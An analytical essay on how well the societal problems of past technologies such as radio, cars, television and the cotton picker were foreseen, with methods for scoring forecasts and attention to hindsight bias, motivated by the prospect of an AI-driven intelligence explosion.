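# How well the societal problems of past transformative technologies were foreseen

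## What it means to foresee a technology's problems

Technology foresight is the attempt to work out, before a technology is widely used, how it will affect society. Engineers, novelists, scientists and government offices have all tried it, and many of them wrote inventories, which are lists of the societal challenges they expected a technology to raise. A societal challenge is a problem that a technology raises for a society as a whole and that calls for a collective decision, such as mass unemployment or an arms race, because no single person can settle it.

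The Collingridge dilemma is the reason for making inventories. People have the most power over a technology while it is young, which is also when they know least about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, habits and institutions have formed around it. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) gives genetically modified food as an example. When companies brought it to market in the 1990s, public opposition surprised both the industry and regulators, and some mistrust remains thirty years later. The paper describes two ways out of the dilemma. Governments can keep their rules flexible enough to change as evidence comes in, or someone can try to predict the effects early.

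Learning from a technology's problems as they appear is easier than foreseeing them, because nobody has to guess. But it requires time between the first signs of trouble and the point where the damage becomes irreversible, and some AI researchers now expect that time to shrink.

### Why the question matters now

An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress in AI, driven by AI doing AI research, which could compress decades of technological change into a few years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, which has the same effect as hiring more and faster researchers. This larger workforce builds better AI systems, which expand it further.

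The first half of the loop is well under way. At the AI company Anthropic, AI systems wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In August 2026, they completed 26% of research and development work under only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

Whether the second half follows depends largely on a ratio economists call *r*, which compares how fast automated research labour grows with how fast new advances get harder to find. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, stays at the same pace if it is exactly 1, and slows if it is below 1. Central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

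Chan and colleagues list several things that could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion: shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take months however skilled the researchers are. Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that they consider such an explosion far from certain. Their warning still carries weight because the more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026) noted in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. They argue that progress of this kind would outrun normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare in advance. Governments can do that only if someone has already identified the problems.

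A thought experiment in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates how little room there might be to learn as one goes. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. People do not speed up to match, so for them it is as though the century had run at its normal pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

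MacAskill and Moorhouse offer their own inventory for an intelligence explosion. It is the fullest now available, but they say that it is incomplete and that the developments nobody has imagined yet "might be most of them". They also claim that many of the major challenges of their compressed decade were not even close to foreseeable, even for someone trying hard. They give this strong claim one sentence, with a footnote to a study of how three science-fiction writers' predictions turned out. If they are right, the present lists leave out much of what is coming, and effort should go into general readiness more than into the listed problems. If most of the problems of past technologies could have been foreseen, the lists deserve more trust, and the harder question is why people did not act on those problems.

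Past inventories of a technology's problems are the main evidence on how far to trust new ones, because their outcomes are known. Nobody can yet compare an inventory for an intelligence explosion with the outcome, and other kinds of evidence are thin. Rahwan and colleagues propose experiments in which volunteers live for a while with a simulated future technology while researchers measure their behavior. These experiments could catch some effects early, but Rahwan and colleagues concede that the world to which the findings should apply does not exist yet and may never exist.

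### The car and the traffic jam

Some effects of a technology are much easier to foresee than others. The usual illustration is the science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl's 1968 remark that a good story should predict the traffic jam rather than the automobile. O'Toole (2025), in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*, found an earlier version by Isaac Asimov, who wrote in 1953 that in 1880 it would have been easy to predict the automobile but very hard to predict a traffic problem.

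Direct effects follow from what a device does. A car moves people quickly, burns fuel, and injures whoever it hits, and anyone who understood the machine could work that out by examining one car. Indirect effects follow from how people, firms and states rearrange themselves around the device. A traffic jam requires many households to buy cars, settle far from work, and set out at the same hour. Shops then move to where the drivers are, which is how The New World's *Predicting the traffic jam, not the automobile* explains the edge-of-town retail park.

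The chain of consequences can be long. In 1972 the editor Gardner Dozois observed that most science fiction could predict the car and some could predict the drive-in cinema, but stories that predicted how the drive-in would change teenage sexual behaviour were very rare. Robert Heinlein had made a similar complaint in 1966, saying he knew of no writer who had foreseen the change in courtship. Sometimes the important consequence arises because people do not adapt. Rahwan and colleagues argue that online tracking turned personal life into a commodity because users did not change their habits to protect their privacy.

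These remarks are good hypotheses but poor evidence, because Asimov, Heinlein and Dozois were making a point about fiction, not surveying what people wrote before cars spread. Modern readers also cannot judge by intuition how hard traffic jams were to predict, because hindsight bias makes a known outcome seem more predictable than it was. Testing the hypotheses requires taking actual inventories of predicted problems and scoring them against what happened.

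### Five verdicts

Suppose that in 1900 a city engineer listed the problems that cars would cause. The engineer warned that streets would clog once ordinary families owned cars and drove to work at the same time. This problem counts as *foreseen* because it occurred and the engineer had named it in advance with roughly the right mechanism. If the engineer had expected constant breakdowns to clog the streets, it would count as *partly foreseen*, which means that someone named the problem but got its mechanism, scale or timing wrong. Shops also left the town centre, which the engineer hadn't mentioned, so that problem counts as *missed*.

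Two more entries describe harms that never happened. The engineer expected out-of-work coachmen to riot. They did not, even though nobody had acted to prevent it, so this entry is a *false alarm*. The engineer also expected petrol stores to burn down whole streets. The council read the warning and made dealers keep their petrol in buried tanks, and the town had no such fires. This is a *self-defeating forecast*, a warning that looks wrong because it led people to prevent the harm it predicted.

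The outcome alone does not distinguish the predicted riots from the predicted fires, since neither occurred. Showing that a warning prevented a harm requires evidence that somebody acted, that they acted because of the warning, and that the harm would otherwise have occurred. The last claim is counterfactual, and people who raised an alarm have an obvious motive for making it, so it seems fair to leave the burden of proof with them.

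A verdict applies to one inventory, not to a whole generation. Even if the engineer missed the retail park, a colleague in the next town may have described it exactly. Anyone can check whether a particular inventory missed a problem, and saying that it did is a much more modest claim than saying that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

### Recall and precision

An inventory of the challenges a technology is expected to raise can be scored on recall and precision. Recall is the share of actual challenges that the inventory listed, and precision is the share of listed challenges that occurred. For example, an inventory might list 20 challenges, 8 of which occur, for a technology that raises 16 in all. Its recall is then 8 out of 16, or 50%, and its precision is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

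Now let the authors write a longer list, or a shorter one, for the same technology with its 16 challenges:

| Challenges named | Of these, came | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 25% | 80% |
| 20 | 8 | 50% | 40% |
| 40 | 12 | 75% | 30% |
| 100 | 15 | 94% | 15% |

Adding entries to a list of predicted problems never lowers recall, but it lowers precision whenever the new entries come true less often than the old ones. When the list grew from 20 entries to 40, only 4 of the 20 additions came true, a rate of 20% compared with 40% for the original entries. Precision usually falls this way because most authors write down the likeliest problems first. An author who started with dramatic but unlikely problems and added mundane, likelier ones later could improve both recall and precision.

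High recall means little until we know how long the list was. An author who names a hundred problems can later claim to have foreseen nearly everything that happened, but a minister reading the list at the time would not have known which fifteen to work on. False alarms can also do harm. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to be able to slow automated AI research, grant that such powers could be abused and that delaying progress has downsides.

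The numbers also depend on the scorer's choices. If 3 of the 8 successes were only partly foreseen, excluding them lowers recall to 31% and precision to 25%. If action prevented 2 of the 12 predicted challenges that did not occur, precision is still 40% by definition, but it seems unfair to count useful warnings as errors. Leaving those 2 out raises precision to 8 out of 18, or 44%.

How finely the challenges are divided affects the percentages more than either adjustment does. "Traffic" can count as one challenge or as three (jams, parking and road deaths). MacAskill and Moorhouse have nine named headings, and the one on destructive technologies alone covers four quite different developments. An author who uses only broad headings will score well on both measures but tell the reader very little. Percentages of this kind are good for comparing inventories that one person has scored in the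 same way, but I would not treat a difference of five points as meaningful.

### Four things a list can get right

Recall and precision reduce each challenge to whether it occurred. Predicting that a challenge will occur is only the first thing an author can get right, and it is often the least useful.

The second is the mechanism, or how the technology causes the problem, because the remedy depends on it. A town that expects breakdowns to block its streets will buy tow trucks, which will not help if the cause is too many working cars in the morning rush.

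Third, a forecast has to get the timing right. Some remedies take years, so a warning that is otherwise correct can come too late to use, or so early that people have forgotten it by the time it matters. The order of events also matters. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient after another. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether models with dangerous biological skills arrive before the safeguards do. MacAskill and Moorhouse sort their entries partly by timing. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, because they expect it to come late, when much more capable AI could help.

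The fourth is relative importance. Our engineer might correctly list road deaths, but as item nineteen, below horses frightened by motor horns. Recall would count the two entries equally. Few inventories indicate how much each entry matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, on a scale that runs from immediate human extinction to the best civilisation people could achieve together. Nobody can measure that, and the threshold doesn't rank the developments that meet it, but it does exclude minor problems such as the frightened horses.

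Eight past episodes provide inventories to judge in this way. The first covers automobiles, radio and television between the world wars, from 1918 to 1939. The second is the debate over nuclear weapons from 1939 to 1950. The third is civilian nuclear power, beginning with President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal of 1953. The fourth is the computer in the 1950s and 1960s. The fifth is the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, in California, where biologists discussed recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. The sixth covers the official programmes on the ethics of genomics and nanotechnology, which date from the 1990s and 2000s. The seventh is the internet, which reached the general public in the 1990s. The eighth is social media in the years before and after 2010.

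## How hindsight and selection distort the score

Anyone who scores an old inventory today already knows which problems occurred. That knowledge can distort their judgment of what an author foresaw and influence which authors they choose to read.

### Knowing the outcome

Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of hindsight on judgment in a 1975 paper, later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students at two Israeli universities a 150-word passage about an event they were unlikely to know, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each passage came with four possible endings, which for the Gurkha campaign were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group estimated the probability of each ending from the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence saying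 which ending had occurred. Each group was given a different ending, so three of the four were given a false one.

Students who read that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57% on average, compared with 34% among students who had read no ending. Those who read that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among students who had read no ending. Fischhoff ran the test six times, using four events and groups of 80 to 100 students, which produced 24 comparisons. In all 24, students rated an ending as more likely when they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

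The students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. This result is the more worrying one for judging old inventories, because a reader who has sat in traffic can mistake half a sentence about crowded roads for the main point of a book mostly about engines.

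Trying to ignore a known ending did not help much. Fischhoff told another 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as if they had not known it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran it with 890 people and found a clear average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who did not. Their pooled effect across all comparisons was only 0.12. A catalogue of replications of Fischhoff (1975)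 lists another failed replication, from 2024, but describes its result in almost the same words as the Brazilian one, so the two may share their data.

Fischhoff, who is not a neutral source, reports in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that later studies found hindsight bias in many kinds of experiments and real settings. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. He also reports that warning people about the bias makes no discernible difference, though helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might. A scorer therefore needs a fixed procedure, because trying to be fair will probably not be enough.

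### What forecasters remember

Forecasters' memories of their own predictions are unreliable too. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of fifteen possible results for each of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. Weeks or months afterwards, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to repeat their original estimates, reconstructing any they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

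Many students dropped out, but 116 completed both rounds. For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of them tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, a share that could easily be due to chance.

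Students believed that 10% of the events they had called impossible in their original forecasts went on to happen. The forecasts they later remembered making contained almost no surprises that large. A futurist's memory of having foreseen something is therefore weak evidence, and a score should rest on what the person wrote at the time.

### How to find a prophet

If 1,000 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin, on average about one will get all ten right and about one will get all ten wrong. A historian can report either person's answers accurately and still make that person look unusually good or bad at prediction.

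The actual number of forecasts is much larger. In an online discussion called *Futurism's Track Record*, one participant pointed to a 1946 story by the science-fiction writer Murray Leinster, which featured networked home computers and something like a search engine. Another replied that magazines had printed so much science fiction, of so many kinds, that almost any invention would have a match. Leinster's story proves that someone could imagine such a network in 1946, but readers at the time had no way of knowing that this was the story to take seriously.

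Some of the selection happens before research begins. People quote, reprint and digitise memos that turned out to be wise, and they also keep predictions that were wrong enough to be funny. Nobody has much reason to reprint a sober, plausible warning about something that never happened, so these false alarms are the most likely to be forgotten, which makes the share of warnings that came true look higher than it was. Searching by outcome adds to the problem, because a search of old newspapers for "traffic jam" will find people who worried about traffic jams. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, met the same difficulty in studying the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

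Futurists can select from their own records in the same way. The blogger Dan Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right still has 20 successes to advertise. To avoid picking favourites, Luu graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Among those with enough concrete predictions to score, the best got 10% right.

Luu then had to choose good forecasters from memory for comparison, and admits that this could introduce its own biases. One was the economist Bryan Caplan, who reported winning all 23 of his bets, mostly by taking the safe side against other people's rash claims. This is a good way to achieve perfect precision, but it would rarely give early warning of a large change.

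### Three scores for Ray Kurzweil

The score also depends heavily on who grades the predictions. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, written in the 1990s. He graded them himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), judging 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86%. He still cited that figure in an interview with Fortune (2017), where he also conceded that he had been wrong to expect self-driving cars by 2009.

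Outsiders graded Kurzweil's predictions less generously. For Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*, volunteers from the online forum LessWrong graded his predictions for 2009. Luu graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions because an article that repeated the 86% figure had cited that list.

| Grader | Predictions graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009, from the book | 86% correct or essentially correct |
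| Armstrong's volunteers | Those for 2009, divided up differently | Just under a third true, a third unclear, a third false |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% correct |

Part of the gap between 86% and 7% comes from the different lists of predictions. Most of the rest probably comes from how the graders interpreted the wording. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, partly because people carried phones in their shirt pockets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on the desk and noted that some devices contained several processors. Luu could have graded more strictly, but gave futurists credit for predictions that came true for reasons other than the ones they had stated.

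A defender of Kurzweil has several good replies. His critics also select which predictions to count. He complains that one listed three accurate predictions and five false ones but left out nearly all the rest. The prediction that "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" comes from a passage about devices that make phone calls, access the web and give directions, which fairly describes smartphones, though it sounds false if read as a claim about laptops. Many of the predictions also depend on the same assumption about the growth of computing power, so one mistake about its pace can make several of them fail.

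Kurzweil's most important reply is about timing. He had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion operations per second, by 2009. In 2010 the fastest machine ran at about an eighth of that speed, and IBM was building one that would reach it in 2012. Kurzweil said his prediction was off by a few years, while a critic he quotes called it "wildly, laughably wrong". He argues that his predictions were for whole decades, and that sceptics had expected such things to take many decades or never happen.

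These replies count against Luu's 7% more than they support Kurzweil's 86%. Kurzweil's own list includes some very easy claims. One volunteer noted that he wrongly predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, but also predicted that local roads would still be mostly conventional. If a grader counts those as two predictions, Kurzweil scores 50% on roads. The volunteers' result is probably the best measure of the book's accuracy, because they graded much the same claims as Kurzweil and had less at stake. But nobody gave other forecasters of the 1990s the same questions, so it is hard to say whether a third is a good score.

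The futurist Andy Hines, in *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, found Kurzweil's scoring "essentially sound" and rated 66% of his own team's forecasts correct. He later graded 100 forecasts from 1967, which a panel convened by Richard Albright had already judged. He was deliberately strict and passed only 49%. Strictness may not explain the whole drop, since the forecasts were different, but he rated another 25% as close, so a more lenient grader could have reported 74%.

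### Vague words, missing dates and warnings that worked

A loosely worded prediction can describe something that has already happened. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argues that if carrying a small digital device counts as the computer disappearing, this had already happened, since smartphones and pocket computers had been on sale for years. Luu did not score the physicist Michio Kaku's statements that something "may" happen, because they would be true whether or not it did.

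A prediction without a fixed date can be defended indefinitely. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. The latest version Luu found, from 2016, gave the date as 2029, so the predicted date had moved 18 years later in 15 years. Kurzweil has also bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. He argued that if one passed in 2033, he would lose the bet but his vision would still be "essentially correct". That may be a fair way to judge him as a thinker, but a four-year error could matter a great deal to a government that had to prepare for the event.

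Self-defeating forecasts, which prompt people to prevent what they predict, are harder to score than vague ones. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may barely notice reports that something did not happen. If so, an averted danger may soon look as though it was never serious, and those who raised the alarm will seem to have panicked. This may have happened to the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975. Records from the time can help distinguish a warning that worked from a false alarm, especially if they show what people did and what reasons they gave. If a comparable country or company ignored the warning and came to no harm, that would be good evidence of a false alarm.

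### Rules for the eight cases

Five rules limit these distortions in the eight cases, though they cannot remove them:

1. Choose a document for its standing at the time. Government reports, conference statements and widely read books qualify if people took them seriously before the outcome was known. An obscure story that turned out to be right does not qualify, and neither does a crank's letter that turned out to be wrong.
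2. Score every claim the document makes about society, including the dull ones. If it is too long, take a continuous stretch and score all of that. Luu did this with Kaku's book, reading from the beginning to somewhere in the middle.
3. Report the false alarms alongside the successes, and call a forecast self-defeating only if records from the time support it.
4. Quote the wording that decides the verdict, so that readers can disagree with it, and take the words in the sense they had when the author wrote them. A claim without a date can still count as foreseen if the mechanism is right, but it earns no credit for timing.
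5. Treat cautious language the same way whatever happened. Most inventories say that a technology "may" cause a problem, and refusing to score such sentences would leave very little to grade. An author who wrote that machines may cause mass unemployment has named that challenge. This earns credit if mass unemployment follows and counts as a false alarm if it does not.

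## Automobiles, radio and television between the world wars

The United States government produced the first official inventories of the social effects of inventions in the 1930s. William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, directed the research for both. The first was a chapter he wrote with his colleague S. C. Gilfillan for *Recent Social Trends*, a survey of American life that President Hoover had commissioned and that came out in 1933. The second was the National Resources Committee's *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937), on inventions that might affect Americans over the next 10 to 25 years. President Roosevelt took its 450,000 words on a weekend cruise down the Potomac, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*

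Inouye and Süsskind (1977), in *"Technological Trends and National Policy," 1937*, called the later report the first modern technology assessment. A technology assessment is an organised study of a technology's likely effects, usually done for a government. The National Academies date modern technology forecasting from a 1945 survey for the US Army Air Forces. The claims are compatible because the Air Forces wanted to know which technologies would matter in war, while Ogburn was interested in how inventions would affect families, towns and jobs.

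### Ogburn's method

Ogburn had published his main idea, cultural lag, in 1922. He divided culture into a material part, such as tools and machines, and an adaptive part, such as laws, families and churches, which has to adjust to the material part. Machines usually change first, and cultural lag is the delay before institutions catch up. Ogburn traced many social problems to this delay. One example in the 1937 report was factory safety, where fast steel machines arrived well before safety campaigns and compensation for injured workers.

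Ogburn also thought that effects come in chains. He compared an invention to a billiard ball that strikes another ball, which strikes a third (Godin, 2010, *Innovation Without the Word*). A new technology usually changed industry first, then institutions such as the family and government, and finally people's beliefs. He called the later links derivative effects, which are roughly what this report calls indirect effects. These effects depend on how many people use the device. One driver on a city street has no particular social effect, but when tens of thousands of cars cross the same junction, the accidents lead people to demand safer roads.

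The chains of effects are hard to follow because other causes contribute at every step. In Ogburn's example, an invention is one of four influences on the first derivative change, so it is responsible for a quarter of that change. If six influences act on the next change, he put the invention's share at one tenth, apparently by adding the six to the original four. Multiplying the shares would give 1/24, which would make the invention's distant effects even harder to predict.

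Ogburn still thought that people could forecast social effects, for two reasons. First, 19 important inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913 took an average of 24 years to get from a working model or patent to practical use, another 14 to reach commercial success, and 12 more to reach important use. A government that noticed an invention early would therefore have decades to prepare. Second, several inventions often push society in the same direction, as cars and telephones both let people live farther from their work. A forecaster can be more confident about their combined result than about the effect of any one invention.

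### A hundred and fifty effects of radio

In the 1933 chapter, Ogburn and Gilfillan listed 150 effects of radio under eleven headings. Government and politics had the most entries, with 25, including copyright problems, legal disputes over the right to the air, and presidents or governors using radio appeals to pressure legislatures.

The list is less impressive as a set of predictions than its length suggests, because nearly every entry describes something that had already happened. American stations had been broadcasting for over a decade. Radio had hurt phonograph sales and created 200,000 jobs, and some places had banned radios in cars for safety. Even the more tentative entries, such as the claim that radio had "perhaps" encouraged suburbs a little, were about the present. The list counts as a forecast only if readers took it to mean that these effects would last or grow.

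On that reading, Ogburn and Gilfillan foresaw the problem of propaganda. Their entry 104 reads "Rumours and propaganda on nationalism have been spread." *Radio Research 1942-1943* describes how, ten years later, the American government had a Radio Bureau to bring the war to the public and analysts in Britain were studying Germany's domestic broadcasts. But Ogburn and Gilfillan gave propaganda only one line, the same space they gave to radio's encouraging morning exercises "a bit". Psychologists were more alarmed. In *Psychology of Radio*, Cantril and Gordon Allport (1935) called radio "preeminent as a means of social control".

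Some of the entries proved too optimistic. Ogburn and Gilfillan thought radio was making campaign speeches "more logical and cogent" and weakening appeals to local prejudice, since a speaker now had to address the whole country. By the late 1930s the priest Charles Coughlin was broadcasting antisemitic speeches to a national audience of millions.

They also listed radio advertising, its ethical problems and the public's irritation with it. Advertising went on to pay for most American radio and television, so they foresaw this challenge, though sponsors were already paying for programmes in 1933. But under industry and business, they listed nothing about the power that sponsors gained over what stations broadcast.

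They also noted that radio made housework and isolation more pleasant, and that some women's clubs found that it competed with them. Political scientists later made the same complaint about television, saying it kept people away from clubs and meetings.

### Thirteen inventions

The 1937 report looked further ahead. According to *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper summary from that year, the committee wanted planners to start work immediately on 13 inventions:

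- the mechanical cotton picker
- air conditioning
- plastics
- the photoelectric cell
- artificial fibres made from cellulose
- synthetic rubber
- prefabricated houses
- television
- facsimile transmission
- the automobile trailer
- petrol made from coal
- aircraft capable of steep flight
- tray agriculture, or growing crops without soil

This was a respectable shortlist. Air conditioning, plastics, synthetic rubber, television and artificial fibres all became very important, although fibres made from oil overtook those made from cellulose. Petrol from coal and tray agriculture stayed marginal in the United States, and fax machines became common only in the 1980s.

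*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that American forecasters of the period were significantly worse at predicting what inventions would do to society than at choosing the right inventions. The table scores the main social changes that the newspaper reported from the committee's work.

| Change the committee raised | What came | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The cotton picker sends Southern workers to Northern and Western cities | Millions went, many before machines picked much cotton | Partly foreseen |
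| The picker disrupts farm tenancy | Cotton tenancy had nearly vanished by the late 1960s | Foreseen |
| The picker alters Southern politics | Politics changed greatly, mainly through the civil rights movement | Partly foreseen |
| Television strengthens propaganda | It did in one-party states; in America advertisers gained most | Partly foreseen |
| New machines add to mass unemployment | Unemployment fell in the war and stayed fairly low for a generation | False alarm |
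| Metropolitan areas keep growing around the car | More Americans lived in suburbs than in central cities by 1970 | Foreseen |
| Air conditioning helps bring factories to warmer regions | Southern industry grew rapidly after the war | Foreseen |
| Trailers change how vast numbers of people live | Mobile homes housed millions, but a small share of the population | Partly foreseen |
| Television and talking pictures transform schools | Schools kept teachers and classrooms at their centre | False alarm |

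Seven of the nine changes happened in some form, but only three happened roughly as the committee described. The newspaper probably picked the most striking claims, so the accuracy of the full report might differ.

It is harsh to call the warning about unemployment a false alarm. The committee said that new machines were only part of the question, and that production would have to rise above its 1929 level just to employ a growing workforce. Production did rise that far, largely because of the war. But the committee took the danger seriously enough to recommend a standing body on technological unemployment, so the warning has to count as a false alarm.

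Nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar and computers are missing from the 13. The committee therefore did not ask planners to prepare for them, though the full 450,000 words may mention them elsewhere. It had a good excuse for omitting nuclear energy, because chemists in Berlin did not split the uranium atom until December 1938. Radar was a military secret. Alexander Fleming had published his discovery of penicillin in 1929, but nobody had yet made it into a usable drug. The committee came closest on computers. It described automation fairly well but gave the central role to the wrong component, the photoelectric cell, which it expected to do calculations and to bring "the automatic factory and the automatic man one step closer".

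These omissions also weaken Ogburn's argument about time. Less than seven years passed between the splitting of uranium and the bombing of Hiroshima. His 50-year average came from inventions that mostly developed in peacetime, without a government spending whatever it took to finish them quickly.

### The mechanical cotton picker

The committee's most impressive forecast was about the mechanical cotton picker, which many farmers doubted would ever work. The Rust brothers demonstrated one in Mississippi in 1936. Observers quoted in Time's *Picker Problems* estimated that it gathered 50% to 75% of the cotton on its first pass, and that trash and stains would cost the grower $3 to $7 a bale. One grower did not want the machine, while another was pleased that he would no longer have to "beg for labor".

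Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, soon passed on a warning that an efficient mechanical cotton picker might displace over half a million tenant families, as *Time* reported. *Technological Trends* asked whether the South's surplus workers would flood Northern and Western cities, and warned that the effect on Black Southerners "may be catastrophic". *Southern Farm Tenancy* (1936) put the number of people living in cotton tenancy at about five and a half million white people and just over three million Black people.

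About five million Black Southerners moved North and West between 1940 and 1970. The mechanical cotton picker became cheaper than hand labour, by an estimated $15 to $20 a bale (Tavernetti and Miller, 1954). Christian and Pepelasis explain in *Agricultural Displacement and Surplus Labor in the South* that leaving the farm was hard for Black workers because plantation skills were of little use elsewhere and segregated rural schools had taught them few others.

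But the committee was partly wrong about the order of events when it expected the mechanical cotton picker to push workers off the land. Texas A&M AgriLife's *H. P. Smith and the Texas State Cotton Harvester* (2014) describes nearly the reverse. In the 1940s mechanical harvesting still fell short of what farmers needed, while farm labour was already so scarce that they brought in workers from elsewhere. Many people had left for war jobs before a machine could replace them, so a planner who waited for the picker to spread would have started too late.

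Much of the migration was also visible by 1937. *Negro Migration During the War* reported that more than 400,000 Black Southerners had gone north in the three years after the First World War broke out. The federal relief agency WPA (1939) estimated that 30 million Americans left farms between 1920 and 1936, while 21 million moved from cities to farms. Tractors were already replacing tenant farmers. The photographer Dorothea Lange (1937) noted that in the Mississippi Delta one man with the best tractor equipment could do the work of eight men and eight mules. Displaced tenants were living in towns and riding trucks back to the fields for seasonal work. Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* reported that in Oklahoma, where drought and tractors arrived together, the Black farm population fell by 27% in the 1930s.

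The committee still deserves credit for applying these trends to the main job that farmers still did by hand, when growers disagreed about whether the machine was useful. It also predicted where the workers would go and who would suffer most.

### Television in the home

In 1937, before Americans had regular television service, the committee expected television to put theatres into millions of homes and to increase the power of propaganda over "a none too critical human race". It was right that television would reach millions of homes, since nearly nine in ten American households had a set by 1960.

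The committee was only partly right about propaganda. One-party governments controlled television and used it much as the committee had feared. In the United States, most persuasion on television came from companies selling goods and, from the 1952 election onwards, from presidential candidates buying advertisements. Ogburn and Gilfillan had described the same commercial system in radio, so the committee could have extended that part of their list to television too.

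### Cars

Forecasts about the car in the 1930s came late, because Americans already owned more than 20 million cars. Ogburn mostly talked about what governments should have foreseen decades earlier. He told the press that highways were too narrow, that cities had spread without planning, that much crime had been preventable, and that small local governments had become inadequate. A newspaper reporter noticed that the last complaint supported a stronger central government, which suited the Roosevelt administration. Ogburn may have been right that planners in 1900 could have foreseen all this, but hindsight bias may have misled him.

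Road deaths and changes in courtship were already visible between the wars, so recognizing them required no forecast. Cars killed more than 30,000 Americans a year in the 1930s, and the annual figure passed 50,000 in 1966. In the 1920s, judges and parents complained about what young couples did in parked cars.

Congestion was only partly foreseen. Narrow highways did contribute to it, but widening them did not solve it, because new road space encouraged people to drive more and live farther out. Ogburn predicted the growth of suburbs more accurately. The committee correctly described the metropolitan area as still "in its infancy".

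The newspaper's account of the car leaves out air pollution. Doctors had warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but the larger problem of exhaust became obvious only when smog settled over Los Angeles in the 1940s. In the early 1950s, scientists traced much of the smog to cars. One car's exhaust disperses without doing much harm, so pollution was the kind of effect that Ogburn's crossroads example should have helped people notice.

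### How much was already visible

Most of the changes that Ogburn and his colleagues correctly predicted had already begun. This is true of nearly all the radio list and of two of the three clear successes in the table, since tenants were losing their land by 1937 and metropolitan areas were spreading. The third success, air conditioning, went further beyond existing trends. But the WPA noted that rayon mills had been settling near surplus farm labour in the South, and the committee wrote only that air conditioning "may or may not" have this effect within a generation.

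Ogburn's method made this likely, because a forecaster who looks for several inventions contributing to the same change will mostly find changes that are well under way. Identifying these is useful to a government, since a visible trend can still grow into a much larger problem, as the migration from the cotton fields did. But the method gives little help with a technology that starts a new trend.

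## Nuclear weapons, 1939 to 1950

Forecasters had no past trend to extend when they considered nuclear weapons. Scientists discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium atom, only in December 1938, and most of the people who listed the consequences over the next few years were physicists working in secret. They had to use what they knew about a bomb's effects to predict how governments would behave once several had one. Novelists had imagined atomic war long before, but officials did not base their plans on novels.

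### A pound of uranium

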